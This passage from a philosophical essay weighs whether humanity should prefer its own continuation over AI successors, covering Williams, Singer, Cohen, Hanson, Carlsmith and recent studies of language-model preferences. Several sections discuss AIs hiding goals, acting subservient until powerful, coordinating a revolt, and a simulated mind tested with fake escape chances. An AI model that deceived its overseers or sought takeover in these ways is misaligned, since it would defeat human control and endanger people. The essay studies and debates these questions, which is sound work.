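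Williams ends with a story about benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens decide our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. The collaborators rely on principles that any rational being could share, so they might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is which side you are on.

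The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks we already rely on this idea whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. We seldom need to state it, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

Singer answered in 2009 that people ask "which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubters look like traitors. He said the question distracts from the more important one of what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but if that happened, he thought we should reject the instinct to side with our own species and do what is right.

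Singer is right that a bully can use the question. But the story is a poor test of loyalty, because the aliens propose to remove billions of people who don't want to go. Someone with no special attachment to humans could object to that, just as Scott Alexander objected that his alien fleet violated basic rights. We need a case without coercion to find out whether loyalty matters on its own.

### Kagan's doubts about Singer

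Shelly Kagan, an ethicist at Yale, long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. The philosopher François Jaquet restates this objection as a dilemma in an abstract in GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet, « WHAT’S WRONG WITH SPECIESISM »*: on one reading, Singer's principle of equal consideration has counterexamples, and on the other, Singer assumes what he set out to prove.

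Suppose Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests means that like interests always have equal weight. Many people would disagree, because they think a murderer's interest in avoiding prison counts for less than an innocent person's, even if both would suffer equally there. Singer could add "unless there is a morally relevant difference between them". But a speciesist thinks species is a morally relevant difference, and the amended principle can't show that he is wrong.

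Kagan doesn't conclude that people should be speciesists, and he thinks most of us aren't, since nobody believes that Superman matters less because he comes from another species. Superman is a person, meaning roughly a rational and self-aware being. Kagan suggests that most people accept "modal personism", which gives extra weight both to persons and to beings who could have been persons, such as a human born with severe brain damage. He isn't confident that anyone can defend this view adequately. In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer says Kagan misconstrues his argument and that natural law theorists commonly defend a similar view, which critics have already discussed at length. Jeff McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015), raises the difficulty that, although a person can survive a brain injury, it is much less clear that the same person could have begun life without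 the genes for a brain capable of a person's mental life.

Kagan's modal personism may support ranking humans above animals, but it doesn't support ranking them above a machine that is a person. Like Superman, such a machine would be a person without being human. Modal personism might even give extra weight to some simpler machines, if better training could have made them persons.

### Keeping what already exists

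Another defence appeals to the value of what already exists rather than to kinship. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better. He thought utilitarians miss this because they care about the amount of value in the world and treat particular things as containers for it. If you love a painting, you don't want to swap it for a slightly finer one. Cohen also thought people can reasonably cherish a thing for its place in their own lives. His example was a worn pencil eraser he had used for over forty years, which he would have hated to exchange even for an identical copy.

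Cohen didn't think this reason always wins. Suppose that humanity has value *H*, a civilisation that could replace it has value *S*, and *k* is the extra weight we give to what already exists. A person who cares only about totals would replace humanity whenever *S* > *H*. A conservative of Cohen's kind would do so only if:

*S* > *H* + *k*

If *H* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, she would refuse a successor 20% better than humanity and accept one twice as good. Cohen gave no such numbers, and we can't work out from the argument how large *k* should be. The argument is a good reply to someone who would let humanity die out for a modest improvement. But *k* would have to be enormous to justify refusing the enormous gains that some successionists expect, although we might not have to choose if the universe has room for both civilisations.

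Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, connects conservatism with valuing in general. He finds it hard to understand how someone could value things but see no reason to sustain them. He also asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that everyone else will die thirty days after them. He expects that many of their projects, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless, even though the disaster wouldn't shorten their own lives. Scheffler concludes that we depend on the survival of later generations more than we realise. On his view, our reasons to care about those generations come largely from our existing attachments, including love of humanity, so those reasons don't depend on a duty to maximise wellbeing.

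Artificial successors might satisfy some of these attachments but not others. A mathematician who wants someone to prove her conjecture might be content if a machine did it, but a man who hopes that his village will still hold its harvest festival might not be content if machines held it. Scheffler's argument supports continuing the things people value, and only some of these need human bodies.

Conservatism is also an impartial defence in one sense, although it doesn't add up wellbeing. It would give a visitor from another planet a reason to preserve humanity, just as it gives us a reason to preserve a coral reef. But because it favours whatever exists, it would also give us a reason to preserve valuable artificial minds once they existed.

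### Humanity as a family

In 2025 the AI researcher Nina Panickssery defended loyalty more directly. She opposes AI successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She concedes that if morality were a quantity for everyone to maximise, it would be hard to justify giving extra value to beings like her. She also doesn't think other people should prefer her family to their own. But she expects most people to want their descendants to exist, and hopes they will work together to prevent the end of humanity. Unlike Matthew Barnett's utilitarian, she isn't making an exception to a principle she accepts.

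Panickssery described her preference as hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. His comparison seems unfair, since love for one's family usually does much less damage, but it does show that having an impulse is different from endorsing it. Panickssery needs to show that her preference is worth endorsing. The reader also pointed out that people can love those who aren't their biological kin. Parents who adopt a child come to prefer that child to strangers, so the comparison with family leaves open whether humanity might one day adopt some machines.

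Another online defender of bias towards humans argued that we decide which beings have moral worth rather than discover it. One of his readers accepted the bias only as a precaution, to keep the choice open until we understood consciousness and ethics better, even if that took millions of years. The defender said he would rather see humans thrive for a few thousand years and die out than have a "robo-Hitler", even a sentient one, eat the galaxy. This isn't really a preference for humans, since he would presumably object to a human Hitler as well.

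AI Frontiers published a more political version in September 2026. Effective altruists who discussed the essay attributed it to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. It argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humans if machines could turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than we can. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which such machines get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. The essay likens the human share to a terrarium, but with Bostrom's figure of 10¹³ stars, that share would be a billion stars. The essay's more serious concern is that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and the machines would choose the machines.

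As evidence that people in the industry think this way, the essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior to us. This is only one person's estimate. The essay also concedes that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians it names want humans to die out, but it still calls their influence an "insider threat" and says the American government should block it.

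Readers replied that a utilitarian who wants happy machines still has to solve alignment, as does Derek Shiller's plan for artificial successors. Others might doubt that machines can be happy at all. One reader complained that the essay rejects impartiality merely because it can lead to an unwelcome conclusion, when slave owners would also have found impartiality's conclusions unwelcome. An unwelcome conclusion can be evidence against a theory, but it is weaker evidence when the people who dislike the conclusion have something to lose if it is true. Humans plainly have something to lose here, but so does anyone who argues that it would be wrong to kill him.

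The essay recommends "Eigenism", a theory in which each person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. One simple way to write this is:

value to me = sum of (my connection to each being × that being's wellbeing)

The formula doesn't guarantee that humans come first. Suppose I have a connection of 1 to each of ten billion humans, and the universe could instead hold Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds, each as happy as a human. The simulated minds outweigh the humans if my connection to each is greater than 10⁻²⁸. An Eigenist could avoid this by limiting how much a large group of strangers can count. But one critic reported that, in the paper setting out the theory, a family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If that is right, such a limit can be hard to accept too.

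### The racist who makes the same appeal

A racist could make no false claims about anyone's intelligence and still say that he feels closer to people of his own race, as Panickssery does to her own kind, and would like the future to belong to them. He may also have many neighbours who agree with him and want to cooperate.

Williams can't dismiss this man for inventing excuses. He also compares loyalty to one's species with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group, such as the Basques. He respects the sense of a rich and particular life these loyalties can give people, but knows they often come with lies about other groups and with violence. He therefore leaves the question of which loyalties are worth having to further ethical argument. Grau is similarly cautious and claims that being human can matter morally, but doesn't say when or how much.

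Much depends on what the man wants to do. Hardly anyone would object to him teaching his grandchildren the songs of his village. But he would wrong other people if he stopped them from voting, and so would a father who did it for the sake of his children. The racism parallel therefore shows that kinship alone doesn't justify everything a loyal person might want to do, but not that all loyalty to humanity is wrong.

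Suppose a man can save only one of two strangers from a fire, and he chooses one because they share his race. Most people would condemn him, even if neither stranger had a special claim on him, but they would not condemn a father for saving his daughter. It is less clear whether saving a human stranger over an equally sensitive machine is more like the father's choice or the racist's. Panickssery's comparison is weakest here, because the father has a relationship with his daughter and nobody has a relationship with eight billion people. Williams would say that we already treat humanity as a group that deserves loyalty, but that practice is what the critic objects to.

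Cohen's conservatism handles the objection about racism better. A racist can use it to claim a reason to preserve his people's valuable way of life, but other valuable ways of life provide the same kind of reason, so it doesn't help him justify ranking his own above the rest. Cohen also didn't think that his argument protected injustice. Eigenism is more vulnerable to the objection because, if people tend to have closer connections with others of their own sex or race, it seems to imply that they should care more about those people. Hendrycks reportedly denies that it supports racism, but he has to explain why some connections count and others don't.

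### A replacement that everyone accepts

Now suppose that nobody uses force or deception. Over several centuries people have fewer children, grow fond of the artificial minds they raise instead, and decide that the minds should inherit the Earth. The last humans die old and contented. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it might involve, so they would find nothing bad in this story. Singer's principle gives no reason to object either, provided people haven't neglected the interests of animals or the machines.

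Loyalty to humanity gives surprisingly little reason to object when humans choose their own successors. Panickssery may want her descendants to keep having human children, but a grandmother who wants great-grandchildren can't claim to be wronged if her grandchildren would rather not have any. The online defender who preferred a short human future to a robo-Hitler made an exception for this case. Williams's point about resisters doesn't apply, because there are none left. He thinks that humans are important from a human point of view, but these humans have chosen successors from that point of view. We can still dislike the prospect today, as our ancestors might have disliked much of what we do.

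Only the conservative still has a specific objection. If every resident of Venice agreed to pull the city down and build a more comfortable one, nobody would have wronged them, but they would have destroyed something there was reason to keep. The same could be true of humanity. The reason to keep humanity would be weaker if its successors continued our music, science and festivals, and Cohen would allow a large enough gain to outweigh it.

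Real consent would be much harder to get than the story suggests. Machines might be so persuasive that people's agreement would not show what they wanted. Some people would also refuse. One participant in the debate about Panickssery's essay imagined that most humans might come to see having an unenhanced child as abuse. A couple who wanted such a child would then need protection from other humans as well as from AI. Someone could think the couple should have that protection without feeling any special loyalty to the species.

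### Favouring one's own and wronging others

If loyalty to humanity is permissible, it has limits similar to those on loyalty to family. A mother may pay for her own daughter's piano lessons instead of a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's kidney when her daughter needs one. These limits matter for friendly AI because making a machine serve people may require treating it in ways that would be terrible if it could suffer.

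Bradley and Saad illustrate this with Emma, a simulated human brain that a company builds in 2080 from the scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants to know what she would do if she were free, so it tricks her into thinking she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. It induces fear and stress whenever she has the wrong thoughts, until those thoughts stop. By the time the company lets customers use her, she has lived through millions of years of this from her own point of view.

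Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in Emma's treatment. The company creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. A kinder company could avoid some of this, but the deception is hard to give up. Emma might behave well only because she knows that people are testing her, so the testers need her to believe that they aren't.

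The company might plead self-defence, but many of the copies it destroys are too confused to threaten anyone, and the company itself created the danger from the later ones. It might shape Emma so that she is happy to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that she can't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent, and that she can't give informed consent if the company has to deceive her. Giving her pleasure afterwards wouldn't erase the wrongs or help the copies that no longer exist. The company could also say that it is acting for the greater good of humanity. Loyal humans will find this tempting, but Bradley and Saad observe that people have committed many atrocities against outsiders to benefit their own group.

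Bradley and Saad apply the same reasoning to future systems that resemble today's AI more than they resemble a brain. Nobody knows whether such systems will have interests, but they argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests are comparable to a human's would mean her treatment needs a justification. They think developers should resolve these problems before creating systems like Emma, but they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or that people should release unaligned machines instead.

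Someone loyal to humanity can accept that advice without giving up anything they care about. If nobody builds Emma, nobody can wrong her, and humans keep control of the future. An advocate for AI welfare and someone who simply prefers humans can therefore support the same delay for different reasons.

They might diverge if machines with interests already existed. Williams thought that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only how we should treat them would seriously underestimate the problem, because the aliens could answer back. If the two species were too different to live together, he thought, the best they could do might be to agree to live apart and not attack each other. Humans might offer conscious machines the same terms. A loyal human could then refuse to let the machines govern her, and defend herself if they attacked, but her loyalty wouldn't entitle her to do to them what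 the company did to Emma.

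## Whether fear of AI is fear of unfamiliar descendants

Nina Panickssery would rather leave the future to humans than to AIs, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers. Robin Hanson, an economist who was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks this argument is mistaken because AIs are also our descendants. In his view, people who want to restrain AIs out of loyalty to their kin are opposing some of their own kin.

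### Two inherited habits

Hanson starts from a rule of thumb that makes people warier of things the less familiar they are. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, he accepts that the rule often served our ancestors well, because strange things are harder to predict and groups of similar creatures are often what he calls fertile factions, in which natural selection favours members who favour each other.

The rule has a large exception for descendants. Children often differ from their parents more than the parents' friends do, and grandchildren differ even more, but people still favour them. Hanson concludes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living at the same time, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even different ones. Few of our ancestors had a chance to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so we never evolved a general habit of favouring distant descendants. When people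 hear that AIs may become powerful and very unlike us, they react as if to a rival, which Hanson thinks is a misplaced instinct.

Robin Hanson calls the fear of AI "othering", or treating AIs as an out-group. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes it partly to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

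Hanson's evidence comes from a series of conversations he recorded about AI risk. A study had found that the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in prediction, gave 0.38%. He recorded the conversations because he had heard a rumour that long discussions closed similar gaps about nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, but not this one. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he reports that certain opinions tended to go together. People who were more partial to humans also tended to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at organising a revolt, to give less moral weight to AIs' experiences, and to believe more firmly in a stable core of human nature. Hanson compares them to people who favour their own race or nation and think badly of outsiders.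 He argues that partiality must be driving these opinions, because the correlations would otherwise be hard to explain.

But one belief about training could produce much of the bundle without any dislike of AIs. Someone who expects training to give AIs alien goals has reason to expect both deception, since an AI might hide such goals, and revolt, since people would stand in its way. Hanson grants that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. He also says that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange minds than most people, but that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. His opponents can likewise argue that the psychological origins of their fear don't obviously make it wrong.

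### How far "descendant" stretches

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), Hanson calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. In this sense, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, markets and law, and he expects those AIs to pass the tendencies on to the AIs they help build.

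Hanson says in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he calls AIs descendants in a technical sense, taken from the general theory of Darwinian selection, in reply to people who call the word a metaphor. In that theory, some things tend to cause similar things later, which have the same tendency, and selection spreads such tendencies. The later things are descendants whether or not they have DNA.

Hanson's notion of a descendant is broad. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles in a similar direction, he accepts that you have produced descendants. They aren't very valuable ones, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them, ending the line much as infertility does for a mule. An avalanche lasts longer but also ends. A computer virus that copies itself is a descendant too, and potentially a more valuable one if it can alter its copies, because its line might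 then continue. A novel resembles its author in some ways, and if it influences other writers, they and their novels are the first author's descendants.

Hanson applies his definition consistently, but the pebble example shows that being a descendant in this sense gives no one a reason to care about you. A novelist who leaves her house to her daughter rather than to her imitators makes no mistake. So Hanson needs a further test of which descendants deserve indulgence. He favours those who inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many circumstances.

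Hanson thinks advanced AIs will do especially well on this test because they are inheriting almost everything they can from our culture. But a virus that spreads by destroying people's files does harm as it spreads, and an advanced AI could do the same on a larger scale. Our grandchildren are also our descendants, so an AI that might kill them fails Hanson's own test. People were already arguing about whether AI might do that before anyone mentioned descendants.

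The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses genes with memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from each other. A human carries many lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. AIs will inherit our memes but probably not our DNA, so if they replaced us, one line would flourish while another died out. The post also points out that Hanson's definition would make the bacteria that leave our guts our descendants. The distinction between genes and memes is a good answer to his claim that hostility to AIs is a "huge evolutionary mistake", because hostility may be a mistake for our memes without being one for our DNA.

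Even if evolution did favour AIs, we would still need a reason to care. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that instinct and tradition have made many people want human descendants, and that calling machines "descendants" doesn't make people want them too. Hanson anticipates part of this objection by imagining someone who wants to do what is right rather than what evolution favours. He answers that few moral thinkers approve of raw fear of "the other". That is true, but moral thinkers do approve of fear that has good grounds, so the question is whether fear of AI has such grounds, and ancestry doesn't settle that.

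Hanson also compares AIs to space settlers. Someone might want to forbid people to leave Earth because space is so big that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone at home. Hanson thinks this would be a mistake because nobody lives in space yet, so there is no rival group to oppose, and the settlers would descend from us. He allows that taking sides might make sense once both groups existed. That is a large exception, because AIs will live alongside the people who make them and could be their rivals as well as their descendants.

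### Values that would change without AI

Hanson's case doesn't depend entirely on the word "descendant". His other main argument is about value drift, a change in a population's values over generations that reasoning did not cause. (Biologists use "drift" more narrowly, for change without selection.) In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he makes three assumptions:

- humans are very flexible culturally;
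- over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change;
- those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

Hanson infers that our descendants will soon have very different values, even without AI. If change came fifty times faster than it does today, a woman would see as much of it between the ages of thirty and eighty as 2,500 years would bring at today's pace. She might share the world with people who were more powerful than she was and whose values were as foreign to her as ours would be to an ancient Athenian. The word "unaligned" describes these people as well as it describes AIs, so he asks why people fear only the AIs.

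Hanson compares a future of fast-changing human descendants with the one his followers feared most, "foom", in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. He sees three main differences in foom: the descendants come from "metal and math" rather than sex and parenting, the change is faster, and one AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader replied that "all humans die" also seemed an important difference. Hanson would answer that the human future isn't safe either. He thinks anyone who finds it much less frightening must believe that fast-changing human descendants are far less likely to kill their elders, and he asks how sure they are of that.

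When Hanson asked people why they trusted unaligned humans more than unaligned AIs, most said that humans would share more of our values, but he found that they couldn't explain why. They still have some reason to be fairly sure. A commenter in the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* argues that raising children mostly works because the structure and growth of the human brain limit what they learn from experience. Current AIs have no such brain, so the same upbringing might produce something quite different. Human values can still vary a great deal within these limits. For example, people today still laugh at Athenian comedies, even though the Athenians kept slaves.

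Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts an exchange that shows how hard it is to say which changes matter. Katja says she wouldn't mind if her taste for broccoli changed, but she wants to keep the underlying value of eating food she likes. Asked for a change that worries her, she suggests AIs that just want to make profit. Robin, who holds Hanson's views, answers that people already want to make profit. That is true, but Katja is worried about AIs that want nothing else. A shopkeeper usually wants profit partly for the sake of something else, such as a holiday with her family, and a future that kept only the desire for profit would have lost most of what she cares about.

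Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) again makes the comparison with human descendants. It appeared in September 2025, on the day Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson paraphrases their argument that how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances, since nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like sucralose or sex with contraception. The argument concludes that we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, that they will kill us to get most of the things they might want, and that few of those things involve joy.

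Hanson objects that by this argument we should condemn any descendants who change through training or selection. If you divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", it implies that the big group will kill the small one, so we should prevent the big group from existing. He also doubts that joy is rare, and thinks people may have a long time to react to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like.

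Hanson's objection succeeds if Yudkowsky and Soares rely only on the general claim that we can infer nothing from training. In a later discussion of his essay, Falk Lieder argued that we can infer something, because a limited mind needs rough detectors for useful things, and we can predict that something new will trigger a detector without being useful, as a sweetener does. Erich Grunewald replied that this wouldn't have let us predict peacocks' tails, poetry or monasteries. If both are right, we can expect training to go wrong but often can't say how. Human children are less risky because we have raised billions of them.

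### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), agrees that people who worry about AI fear an uncontrolled "other", but asks whether that is always wrong. He notes that Yudkowsky and those who share his fears are generally happy to care about AIs' welfare and don't mind that they run on silicon. Carlsmith worries that humanity as a whole will treat digital minds horribly, but he doesn't think this kind of speciesism explains their fear.

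Some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you may reasonably fear for your children and try to stop him if he gains power. Carlsmith urges caution because people have often mistaken the different for the dangerous, but he points out that liberal tolerance has always had limits. Ethics also has to distinguish what has moral standing from what doesn't. He thinks you may own a laptop but not a slave, and that a toy programmed to say "Biden" shouldn't get a vote. People who condemn racism usually appeal to something that all races share, such as humanity or sentience, and some things lack it.

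Carlsmith then reconstructs Hanson's charge as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, or to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Neither belief is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that these beliefs are false, which Hanson defends by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people expect and future humans less like us.

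Hanson argues that AIs will be like us because companies will build them to fit jobs designed for humans, and because law and competition will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer an AI's values from the role it fills, since a spy can be an excellent embassy clerk. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power. This is a bigger problem for Hanson because he thinks law and competition, rather than goodwill, keep the peace, and a law restrains only those who can't safely ignore it.

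A stronger point for Hanson is that makers keep testing and changing their products. In the discussion of his 2025 essay, Vasco Grilo quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry's comparison between AIs and dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have selected against aggression for so long that most dogs are friendly. AI companies likewise decide which systems to develop and release. The comparison gives some reason to expect friendly AIs while people control this process, but animals that escape human control can become feral, and breeders have never had to deal with dogs more intelligent than themselves.

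Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much values will change, but grants it for the sake of argument. He supposes that even without AI, people's values would drift until they made a world that we would find worthless, however long we thought about it. Hanson treats this as a reason to fear AI less. Carlsmith replies that if you care about the future having value, it is a reason to steer human values too, and doesn't make AI less worrying.

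Steering can leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, so it needn't fix today's opinions in place. It also needn't involve brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't changed Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that training an AI today doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and that it raises much more serious worries about brainwashing.

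Hanson's supporters can say that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad the process that created them didn't produce people with other values instead. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad we hadn't steered more carefully, but their gratitude wouldn't show that we had done well.

Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection, that they did not try to steer our values. Perhaps they would. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, and then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't rely on this argument, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. He seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even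 on reflection and that we should follow their example by not steering the future. Carlsmith observes that this seems likely to lead to a future that horrifies us.

This reply shows that indifference doesn't follow from drift, but a narrower criticism remains. Someone who fears changed values in AIs but never considers changed values in her great-grandchildren may be inconsistent, unless she can point to a difference such as speed, reversibility or the chance that everyone dies. Hanson himself isn't indifferent to human drift. He wrote the essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, and in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* he describes how people discover in old age that their culture has changed, apparently even in its deepest values.

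Carlsmith is still uneasy about trying to choose the values of future people, even though he grants that without such control their values would horrify him. He thinks Hanson is right to connect this unease with attempts to control AIs' values, and that people who work on alignment should feel it.

A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* argues that aligning AI wouldn't by itself stop value drift, and that fast AIs would speed it up, so people need to learn to judge which changes are good before they allow large ones. Hanson fears that a civilisation that tried to prevent drift might never settle other stars. The commenter replies that we could spend much more than ten years out of a billion on the problem before giving up. This reason for delay doesn't depend on preferring humans to AIs.

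### Whether AIs would take sides

Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on the essay that Carlsmith had left out part of Hanson's argument. People who "other" a group tend to see its members as alike, and many stories about AI takeover assume that AIs would unite against us. Barnett compares AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but don't unite because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side.

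If AIs are similar, a violent takeover would be hard to organise. An AI that wanted one would have to tell others, and any of them might expose the plan. An AI trained to catch deception would have no reason to protect a deceiver just because both are AIs. Barnett adds that we shouldn't assume, as in some takeover stories, that many copies of one model are a single agent.

One reader answered that Barnett's argument assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. Without that assumption, humans could fare about as badly even if the AIs failed to unite, just as competition between farmers doesn't help their hens. Barnett's point therefore suggests that a coordinated revolt is less likely, but it offers less reassurance about AIs that pursue separate aims and have no use for humans.

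### What trained models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer, which bears on Hanson's claim that AIs will inherit our values. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), measures these preferences by having models choose between pairs of outcomes. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), that study found that different models share a broad ranking, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above debt.

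Researchers make a model choose between two outcomes and repeat this with many pairs. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, explains that forced choices are useful because companies train models to give evasive answers to open questions about values. The researchers then look for a number *u*, called a utility, for each outcome that best predicts the choices. In one common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a model chooses A over B is:

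1 ÷ (1 + e^(*u*(B) − *u*(A)))

If the utilities are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Finally, the researchers check whether the utilities predict choices they left out of the calculation.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven AI models' preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies, and found that each model's choices mostly fitted a single ranking. Utilities estimated from some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic, where guessing would get about half right. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so a model that consistently ranks one outcome above another may not act accordingly.

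Rankings also don't show how much more a model values one outcome than another, which can vary a lot with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* measured preferences among 50 outcomes across different contexts in which people might use the model. The rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings), but the exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, as if one outcome were worth ten of the other in one context and almost twenty-five in a different context. Human life and self-preservation, on which the most worrying conclusions of earlier studies had depended, were among the least stable topics.

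Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where models estimated what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a rug, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the lamp for the rug. The answers departed from this pattern so much that no single set of utilities could faithfully summarise them. This shows that a model can produce precise figures that aren't based on a stable scale, but it doesn't directly show that models' own preferences are inconsistent, because the judgements were about other people's preferences.

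A model can have preferences that aren't human-like. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' value profiles with those of World Values Survey respondents. The average distance between people was 0.527 on the paper's scale. Closed models were 86.7% farther than this from the human average, at about 0.98, and open models were 42.7% farther, at about 0.75. Most of the leading models were closest to a human type that covers only 10.5% of respondents. The paper attributes this to training that rewards the values people publicly approve of rather than those most people hold.

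Hanson could welcome this result because it suggests that models have inherited our ideals, even if not our habits. Carlsmith could answer that a system can learn which answers people approve of without sharing their ideals, as a spy in an embassy does.

The studies provide very little evidence about AIs far more capable than these models. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Hanson quotes, expect that an AI "may act subservient while it's young and dumb" and want something else when it is powerful. If, for example, Hanson's theory gave a 90% chance of seeing models with roughly human-sounding preferences today, and Yudkowsky and Soares's gave 80%, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give Hanson's a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. A test that clearly separated the two theories would need a system powerful enough to ignore the people testing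 it.

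## What the origins of a belief show about its truth

Robin Hanson thinks people fear AI because of a wariness that helped their ancestors. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, thinks some people welcome replacement by AI because the idea relieves their distress. Even if both explanations are correct, they don't show that either group is wrong about AI, because many true beliefs have unflattering causes.

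### When a cause counts against a belief

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth. The philosopher Guy Kahane sets out the form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011):

1. A person holds a belief because of some cause.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth of the matter.
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

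Kahane's simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. The coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true, so she should give up the belief once she remembers how she got it. A doting mother who would admire whatever her son did is in much the same position.

Without the second premise, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is correct, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find something wrong with Marx's reasons.

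To undermine a belief, an off-track cause also has to explain nearly all of why the person holds it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no objection to relativity, because he had good scientific reasons for it. Marx's illness may likewise have drawn his attention to something that he then found good reasons to believe. Those reasons would justify his belief unless the illness also distorted his judgement of them.

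Probability makes the test more exact. When we learn that someone holds a belief, the odds that it is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance she would believe it if true ÷ chance she would believe it if false)

If a careful witness would believe a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, her belief triples the odds that it is true. If she would believe it out of vanity 90% of the time either way, her belief neither raises nor lowers the odds. Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can remove a person's justification for a belief but can't show that the belief is false, and that a similar argument may apply to people who believe the opposite.

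Arguments about a belief's origins matter most when people can give no further reasons for the belief. If an engineer trusts a bridge out of vanity, other engineers can still test the bridge. But if a woman believes that human lives matter more than those of equally sensitive machines, her only reason may be that it seems obvious. If it seems obvious because of something unrelated to whether it is true, she has nothing left to support the belief.

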